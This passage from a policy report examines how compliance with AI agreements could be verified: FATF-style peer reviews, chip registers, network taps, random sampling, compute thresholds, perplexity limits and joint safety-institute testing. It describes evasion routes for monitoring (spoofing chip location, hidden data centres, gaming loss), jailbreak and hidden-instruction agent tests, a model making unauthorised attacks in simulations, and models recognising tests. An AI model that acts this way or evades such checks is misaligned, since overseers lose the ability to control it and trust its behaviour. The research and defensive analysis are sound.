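It is also hard to establish statistically how well scores predict accidents. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and a well-supervised airline has one fatal accident per million flights. With good supervision, the country would average one fatal accident every ten years. If poor supervision doubled the risk, the country would still have a 37% chance of going five years without a fatal accident, compared with 61% under good supervision. Researchers can pool data from many countries, but those with high scores also tend to be richer and have newer planes and better airports, which may also reduce accidents. A high score is good evidence that a regulator is competent, but much weaker evidence of how many crashes it prevents.

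ICAO moved its audits from a fixed cycle to continuous monitoring so that auditors can return sooner to states with more serious problems. An advisory group made 41 recommendations for improving the audit programme, and ICAO had carried out 27 of them by December 2024, according to its *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. Despite measures to discourage delays, ten audit activities were postponed at states' request between 2022 and 2024.

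### Box-ticking, powerful members and poor countries

The most common criticism of FATF's reviews is that governments pass laws to please the assessors and then neglect those laws. FATF accepts this criticism, and complained in 2022 that many countries still took a "tick box" approach. It therefore puts more weight on results in the round of evaluations that began in 2024. It reviews countries every six years instead of roughly every ten, and gives them three years to complete the most important improvements (FATF 2022, procedures page).

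A country's good rating also does not guarantee that all its banks have adequate controls against money laundering. In 2018, FATF gave the United Kingdom some of the best results of any country it had assessed. In 2021, the British bank NatWest pleaded guilty to failing to monitor a jewellery business that had deposited about £365 million between 2012 and 2016, mostly in cash and some of it in bin bags. A few assessors cannot reasonably be expected to find one customer of one bank in three weeks, and Britain did eventually prosecute.

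Critics also argue that the system favours powerful countries. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* reports some researchers' view that richer countries still largely drive FATF's agenda. Most poorer countries take part mainly through the regional bodies. Richer countries get better scores, but they can afford more investigators, so the scores alone are not evidence of bias. How richer countries are treated after a bad score is better evidence of whether the system favours them.

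In 2016, FATF rated the United States non-compliant on transparency of company ownership, though hiding who owns a company is one of the main ways to hide dirty money. It has never put the country on the grey list, because the US had too few bad scores elsewhere. FATF raised the rating in 2024, after Congress required companies to report their owners. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted all American companies from that requirement. FATF's members can ask a country to correct such backsliding, but they can demand a formal new rating only on six core Recommendations, which do not include company ownership. Public warnings also require consensus, which a country can block more easily if it has influential friends.

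Poor countries have fared worse. More than half of the countries on the grey list in early 2025 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), although it noted that the list was already changing. Listing can make it harder for people and businesses in these countries to pay for imports or receive money from relatives abroad, even though criminals may launder very little through them compared with London or New York.

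In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria to prioritize reviews of its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors of more than $10 billion. FATF (2024) expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. According to its announcement, the least developed countries would not get priority unless members agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under the detailed procedures, however, those with financial sectors of more than $10 billion avoid immediate review only if members agree that they do *not* pose a significant risk.

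By June 2026, six of the 22 countries and territories listed in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) were in Sub-Saharan Africa. The new criteria account for little of the improvement so far, because several African countries had completed their action plans.

Charities also complained about FATF's Recommendation on nonprofit organisations. It was meant to stop terrorists from abusing charities, but some governments used it as an excuse to restrict critics, and banks became reluctant to serve charities that worked in war zones. FATF revised the Recommendation in 2016 and 2023, and now tells governments to focus on the organisations at real risk and not to disrupt legitimate work. A country that harasses charities can therefore receive a lower rating. A government might similarly cite an international principle on AI safety to justify shutting down a chatbot run by a news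 site that criticises it, so reviewers should also score whether governments abuse their powers.

### What a review of AI oversight could score

An AI review could borrow FATF's two sets of scores. Reviewers would read a country's laws first, then ask for evidence of what officials had done with them.

| Task | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about incidents | The law defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it | The share of incidents in victims' records that developers also reported on time |
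| Testing models | The regulator can order access before release | How often it obtained that access, and what changed as a result |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A named official can order a shutdown | How long the last unannounced drill took |
| Punishing violations | The law provides for large fines | How many violations the regulator found, and what each one cost the developer |

The reviewers could also trace one case, such as the Medicare breach, from beginning to end. They could ask when any American regulator learned of the breach, whether the law required OpenAI to report it, and whether anyone had checked the company's account of when it discovered it. If American officials could not produce the records, that would count against them under FATF's rule on the burden of proof.

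Governments would probably accept such a review more readily than inspections of data centres, because the assessors would not need model weights or chip locations. They would mostly examine statutes and case files, and interview officials, developers and outside testers. The assessors would see some secret information about enforcement, but FATF's confidentiality agreements already cover similar information.

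A review of a country's regulator would not establish whether a particular model was safe. An excellent regulator could still miss one dangerous capability, as the American aviation regulator missed the fault in the 737 MAX. Timing is another problem, because a developer that released a model every three months would release 24 between reviews held six years apart. A country's average performance also means less in AI than in banking. If ten of a country's 1,000 banks have terrible controls, the other 990 still matter, but if one of its five frontier developers has terrible controls, that developer may account for most of the danger. Reviewers would therefore need to examine how the regulator handled each developer.

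Market pressure might work on some countries. An insurer could charge more to cover AI services from a listed country, or a hospital could refuse to buy them. A small state that wants foreign companies to build data centres there would have good reason to care about being listed. But Monaco's banks need American and European banks far more than those banks need Monaco, while much of the world depends on AI developers in the United States and China. Customers can't easily punish a country whose models they have no good substitute for. FATF has never grey-listed the United States or China.

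## Proposals for verifying limits on AI computing power

Banks and customers have little leverage over the United States and China, so several research groups have studied how the two countries could check on each other directly. Most of their proposals focus on computing power. A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size, for example, and each side would then want evidence of how the other was using its chips.

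Developers need chips, data and algorithms to train an AI model. Harack and colleagues consider chips the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But China has its own chipmakers, so nobody could compile a complete register of chips without its help.

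Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A typical AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A cheat would need about 32,000 chips to finish a banned run in 90 days. That is a lot to hide in one building, but a small share of the chips on sale. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A register that missed 2% of those shipments could miss enough chips for a banned run.

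### From a list of chips to a yes-or-no answer

If State A has a data centre with 50,000 chips and State B wants to know whether anyone there is breaking the treaty, State A first declares each chip's serial number and location, and State B compares the list with manufacturers' sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes similar checks on American chips sold abroad, covering where the chips are, who uses them and what for. These checks could be in place in about a year.

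Inspectors then visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a way to locate chips remotely. Servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km. A government could defeat this method by extracting the secret digital key that a chip uses to prove its identity and having another device answer in the chip's place.

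*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system for rival states. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes through the data centre's cables and calculate a hash of it, a short code that identifies the data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. State A keeps the data and State B receives only the hashes.

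State A is now committed to its records without knowing which ones State B will check. State B picks some at random, and State A loads the original data for them into computers in a secure room with no outside connection. These computers check that the data match the hashes. They then rerun part of the declared work, such as a few steps of a training run, and compare the results. They show State B only what the two sides agreed to disclose, perhaps just "matches" or "does not match", and then wipe their memory.

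The draft assumes that neither side will trust the other's chips, even after inspecting them, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip has no hidden changes. It therefore proposes repeating each calculation on several simple devices from different suppliers. Guards and cameras would also have to watch the equipment constantly.

### How much random checks can catch

If State A has falsified a fraction *f* of its records and State B checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

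1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This works about as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand. Smaller frauds need more checks. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and State B would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Whether a 1% fraud matters depends on the treaty's limit. Over a year, 1% of the work of 50,000 chips is 182,500 chip-days, which is about 6% of a run of 10²⁶ operations but 63% of a run of 10²⁵. The records must also cover equal amounts of computing, because otherwise State A could hide a huge job in a single record.

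Inspectors can't find unrecorded work by sampling. For that, they need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, showing that the declared work explains nearly everything the chips could have done. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 4.5 million chip-days. If the records and idle time account for 4.4 million, the missing 100,000 would be enough for only 3.5% of a run at the 10²⁶ limit. Power meters can help show whether chips really were idle.

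Even honest records will sometimes fail a check. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on two machines. If 0.1% of honest records fail, a batch of 300 checks has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for an agreed procedure in which State A reveals increasingly detailed information until both sides can attribute the failure to error or malice. This procedure may be harder to negotiate than the technology, since State A will not want to reveal its most secret records over an innocent error.

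### RAND's six layers

The draft relies mainly on network taps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, instead proposes six kinds of evidence, so that the system can still work if one fails. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
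| Security features inside AI chips | The chips' own logs | A supplier may have tampered with the chips, and older ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Physical signs of how hard the chips worked, compared with reruns of declared work | Probably needs a separate trusted set of computers |
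| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily confirm it |

The last three layers need little or no new technology. How well they would work depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. If 100 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With ten people, it falls to 18%. AI may make these layers less effective, because a developer whose AI agents do most of the work needs fewer human accomplices.

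Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent". If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have a 98% chance. The true figure would probably be lower, because some layers share a weakness. A loyal team can defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and a secret data centre would have no taps or power meters.

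The RAND researchers also warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. For instance, some chip features that report violations could also switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

### Oxford's joint data centre and MIRI's inspectors

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose that operators add simple monitoring hardware to existing data centres and that rival states create a "mutually verified data center" to analyse the evidence confidentially. Each state would have to be sure that this centre ran only agreed programs and leaked nothing.

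The Oxford researchers deliberately planned for difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover even secret military uses. A plan that works under those conditions should work under easier ones. But the joint data centre requires both sides to trust the same machines, which the network-tap draft describes as unrealistic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes a method that is meant to work without shared trust, by recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and inspectors would still have to establish whether that work was permitted.

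In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, arguing that inspectors can often make up for missing technology. One measure they favour is a limit on how quickly data can leave a group of chips, for example 128 of them. When many groups train one model together, they must constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas answering users' questions mostly involves sending text. An update for a model with a trillion parameters could take up two terabytes. Sending it over a link of ten megabytes per second would take more than two days, and a training run needs thousands of updates. The same link could easily carry the text. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, though better methods of distributed training would make it less effective.

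MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the report, adds that a market for chips specialised in running finished models has emerged since 2024. A determined state might still train models on these chips, so MIRI wants chips explicitly designed to be incapable of training.

MIRI's proposals would probably require more access than governments would now accept. The institute believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. If that is true, almost any inspection would be justified. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research. Restricting research would be harder to verify than restricting training, since a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips.

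The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues, published by the Safe AI Forum, is less specific but may be more useful politically, because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which presumably cover inspections, cryptographic methods and monitoring hardware respectively. The paper treats these approaches as complementary and says that they vary in maturity. It also calls for research on verification that both China and the United States can trust. This is sensible, since each country would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device designed only by the other.

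### What could be ready, and when

| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Could start almost immediately, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on exported chips | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Network taps built from existing parts | Weeks or months to install (a design goal) | *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* |
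| One type of secure monitor attached to each chip | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verifying rules on computing in data centres | Within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates assume that someone pays for the work and that governments cooperate. Scher and Thiergart made them in November 2024, two years ago. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support developing such tools.

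Recent Nvidia chips already come with one technology useful for verification, confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it good enough for checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale, but not for the most secret computations.

Power monitoring is less certain. The early results in the Lowy Institute commentary are encouraging, but Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to be difficult to use against a state that is trying to deceive inspectors. They expect it to be easier if inspectors can briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use as an open research problem.

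Hidden data centres are the biggest gap in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts the detection threshold at facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but this figure comes from a single analysis, and researchers have done little work on active concealment. A hidden site of that size would need 289 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations and only 29 days for one of 10²⁵. According to the survey, legal and commercial barriers may stop verification before technical ones do.

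### Thresholds that go out of date

Any fixed limit on computing power goes out of date as AI becomes more efficient, and this is a more serious problem for all these proposals than any flaw in the equipment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues put many AI tests on a single scale, estimates that efficiency increases about sixfold a year.

Other estimates vary widely. An older study found a gain of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, based only on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. The table applies these rates to the run that now needs 32,000 chips for 90 days.

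| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 5,400 | 890 |
| 16-fold | 2,000 | 130 |
| 60-fold | 540 | 9 |

The highest figure is probably misleading here because it measures how little compute developers need to match abilities that someone has already achieved, and it relies on outside estimates of companies' compute use, which can be badly wrong. But even at sixfold, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would fit in a small data centre within two years. If the best detection method can find only sites with 10,000 chips or more, it would miss that data centre.

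*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world. A treaty that banned only larger training runs would have allowed all of them.

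backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most proposed treaties that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. That may be true, but the models below the line still matter. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs of Training Compute").

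Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use 10²⁵ instead, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Lowering the limit tenfold helps, but if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it offsets only about 15 months of gains. Governments could agree in advance to lower the limit every year, but they would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses.

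### OpenAI's alternative: how well a model predicts text

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring the model itself. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

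loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A better model has a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

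The great advantage of this yardstick is that efficiency gains don't make it outdated in the same way. A model that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute still counts as equally advanced. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of OpenAI's data for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

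Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss does not capture much of what makes models capable, because it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. He also thinks the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This criticism is convincing, because a company at the limit could keep making its model more dangerous for months without changing its score. Pachocki acknowledged that his measure leaves out progress after pretraining.

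Comparing companies is also difficult. David Manheim, who worked on the Oxford report, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.6, so the second looks much more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. Finding a suitable test would be harder, because OpenAI used its own private code, which it presumably won't share with its rivals or with the Chinese government.

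*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a limit on perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways to slow AI development. The three are researchers at the AI Futures Project, which advocates audits of how companies use compute. They note that a developer could game the limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, because such a model would predict ordinary text badly. If it gave the correct token a one-in-a-billion chance once in every 1,000 tokens, its loss would rise by about 0.02, roughly a year's progress at the old rate. Manheim had argued in November that perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, unless a developer sabotages it on purpose. That argument is reasonable for voluntary pledges between companies, but a treaty between rivals has to account for sabotage.

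### Limiting research instead of single training runs

Even before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, supporters of compute verification had proposed another response to rising efficiency. They would limit how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable, whatever the size of each training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then cap capabilities research at 15% of their compute, compared with 64% in the proposal's example of a company with no cap.

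The authors roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The cap would need to fall over time, because if efficiency rose sixfold, 15% of a company's compute could achieve next year what 90% achieves now. But the cap should also slow these efficiency gains, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A limit on the size of single runs would not slow them, because a company could still run thousands of small experiments.

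Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the resources that go into AI research requires this kind of accounting, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. For example, if companies agreed to wait before using a new model in their own research, one could cheat by running the model on unmonitored chips. Limits on perplexity also require it, since auditors can measure only the models they know about. Lifland is probably right, and this argument is the best reply to those who conclude from Anthropic's figures that counting chips is pointless. The figures are much stronger evidence against a fixed threshold for each model than against tracking chips.

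In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic audit method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough to complete nearly two runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An audit with that margin could show that a company had roughly kept to its cap, but not that it had avoided a particular forbidden run. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as research on capabilities, which could be hard because teaching a model to find its own mistakes, for example, may make it both safer and more capable.

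Companies have begun to publish some of these numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The figures are self-reported for now, but the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit are also due to monitor them.

### Principles that chip records cannot address

Most AI principles don't concern how much computing power is used. Suppose two companies each train a recruitment model on 100 chips for a week. Each run takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/4,000 of the 10²⁶ limit. If one model rejects qualified women and the other doesn't, the companies' chip registers and power readings could still be identical. Chip records also don't show whether a company had the right to use people's personal data, or whether it told customers that they were talking to a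 machine.

Even for safety, a limit on compute is only a proxy. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a developer stayed under a limit on training operations doesn't establish that the limit addresses the danger. Similarly, for human control, a register of chips would help officials find and switch off the computers running a dangerous model, but it wouldn't show whether the model obeys its operators.

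More detailed records could help with some of these principles. If network taps had captured the recruitment model's inputs and outputs, the secure computers could confirm that a particular model had rejected a particular applicant. Inspectors could then be sure they were testing the model the company had used, not a fairer one prepared for their visit.

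## Testing AI models as evidence of compliance

Hardware records can help show which model a company used, but someone still has to test how that model behaves. The main international group working on such tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then renamed it and made the United Kingdom its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

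### Testers who need an invitation

The network develops and compares ways of testing AI. It does not rule on whether a company or government has kept a promise, which is an inspectorate's main job. Its members also have their own aims. The American member, CAISI (2026), promised to use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for better measurement.

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to give testers access to their models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls itself a research institution and an "independent technical partner to labs". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the institute test their new models, and Anthropic had already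 declined once that month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which almost certainly needed OpenAI's help. Still, testers who need a company's permission may never see the model it most wants to hide. The European Commission is the exception among the members because it has a legal right to evaluate models on the EU market.

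An advantage of voluntary access is that engineers may show a research partner problems they would keep from an official who could fine their employer.

### The joint exercises

The network has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which was a trial on one model and is described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The reports on the other two do not list the United States as a participant.

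The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave two models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or violations of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers judged the answers, and a third AI model graded them for comparison.

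The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's money or private data to a stranger.

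| | Conversations, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes taking part | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open model |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Range across languages | Above 80% and above 60% | 33–57% and 14–35% |
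| How often AI and human graders disagreed | Up to 19%, depending on language | 15–36% for one AI grader, 23–41% for the other |

In conversations, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of them acceptably. But on privacy, one model did about 8 percentage points worse in English than in its best other language, and the other did 14 points worse. Results in one language therefore don't reliably predict results in others.

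The AI grader's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. These differences most often arose when the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

The agents' low scores exaggerate the danger because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. A treaty would need separate scores for harmful behaviour and incompetence.

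For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU testers varied the settings on two other models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate as testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Raising the limit on how much text the models could process per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. However, the models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

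All these models are old by now, and their scores say little about current ones. The lessons about method should last longer.

### What a treaty would have to specify

Suppose a treaty required agents to pass 90% of safety tasks, and inspectors used 156 tasks, as the network did. An agent that passes 92% of such tasks in the long run would fail the inspection about 18% of the time, and one that passes 88% would pass the inspection about 22% of the time. With 5,000 tasks, both errors would almost never occur.

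Adding more tasks would not correct the bias from a lenient grader. One of the AI graders disagreed with humans on an average of 23% of the agents' results. If every disagreement had been in the agent's favour, a true pass rate of 46% would have appeared as 69%. The treaty would therefore have to name the grader, or at least require humans to recheck a random sample of its decisions.

It would also have to fix the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test computer system each time it tries. It will probably look harmless if tested once, but over ten attempts it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that wants to stay below a limit on dangerous capabilities therefore has a reason to stop after one. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*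 (2026), covers how to bring out a model's full ability and how to make tests comparable. It is only advice, but treaty negotiators could turn much of it into rules.

A treaty body would also have to be more open about which models failed than Vij and colleagues were. They named the two models they tested but did not reveal which one got which score. That is reasonable in research on methods, but scores that can't be matched to a model would be useless for enforcement.

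### "This model was tested for dangerous capabilities before release"

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test of this claim because an outside evaluator has published a timeline of its testing. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, says in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The system card lists the company's own evaluations of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. The claim is therefore true, but an outsider would want to know more before relying on it.

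To check that customers got the model that was tested, an evaluator could record a hash of the model's weights, and an inspector could later compare it with a hash of the weights on the company's servers. Matching weights would not be enough, because variants built on the same underlying model can behave very differently, as SecureBio found when it tested several. With the separate biological filters off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. An updated variant refused all of them. The record must therefore cover the whole product, including filters, standing instructions and tools, and someone must check it again after each significant update. As an inexpensive extra check, evaluators could put a random sample of their questions to the public version and compare the answers.

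Whether a test was adequate depends on its purpose. Evaluators should remove a model's safeguards to find the worst it could do, and leave them on to find what an ordinary customer could do with it. SecureBio tested both ways. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with the cyber safeguards turned off and warns that the results do not describe the public version. An inspector would also need the full logs, to see how many attempts the model had and whether the company had known the questions in advance. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, which may be enough for a specialist with ready-made tests but probably not for one who has to look for a new kind of danger.

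OpenAI acted on SecureBio's result. After learning that the first variant rarely refused requests, it supplied an updated one, which SecureBio then tested. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the update strengthened a second layer of defence.

The record for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is less clear. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI released the model, British testers found it made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The release may still have been justified, because the testers had switched off filters designed to block such attacks. But an outsider cannot tell from the test alone whether anyone at OpenAI weighed the finding. A company could make this checkable by writing down, before each test, which results would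 delay the release and who would decide. France's institute similarly advises evaluators to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

### Why a good score does not prove safety

A model that breaks into a realistic test network once has the ability to do so. Failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have used poor instructions or stopped too soon. Good behaviour is even harder to prove, because a model may behave differently outside the test.

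In late November 2026, two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the British government that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as reported in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

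One difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Faisal reports that in the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 850 of them. If it might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test, only the other 150 runs are good evidence about ordinary use. Those runs show with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs counted.

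According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, looking inside the model cannot yet settle the matter either. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models' visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence.

The UN board is more hopeful about checking whether a company followed agreed procedures for testing a model and reducing its risks. It thinks such checks are possible now or in the near future. Negotiators would therefore do better to write "the company ran these tests and met these conditions before release" than "the model is safe". Inspectors could verify the first claim, though a model that met every condition could still cause harm.

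### Fairness and privacy depend on where and how you measure

Laws and customs affect what counts as a violation of fairness or privacy, whereas a model's ability to break into a given test network is the same in every country. For example, the institutes found it hard to agree on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense under Canadian law.

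Even within one country, the result of a test can depend on which measure the testers use. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to flag claims for fraud investigation, and testers compare two groups of 1,000 claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
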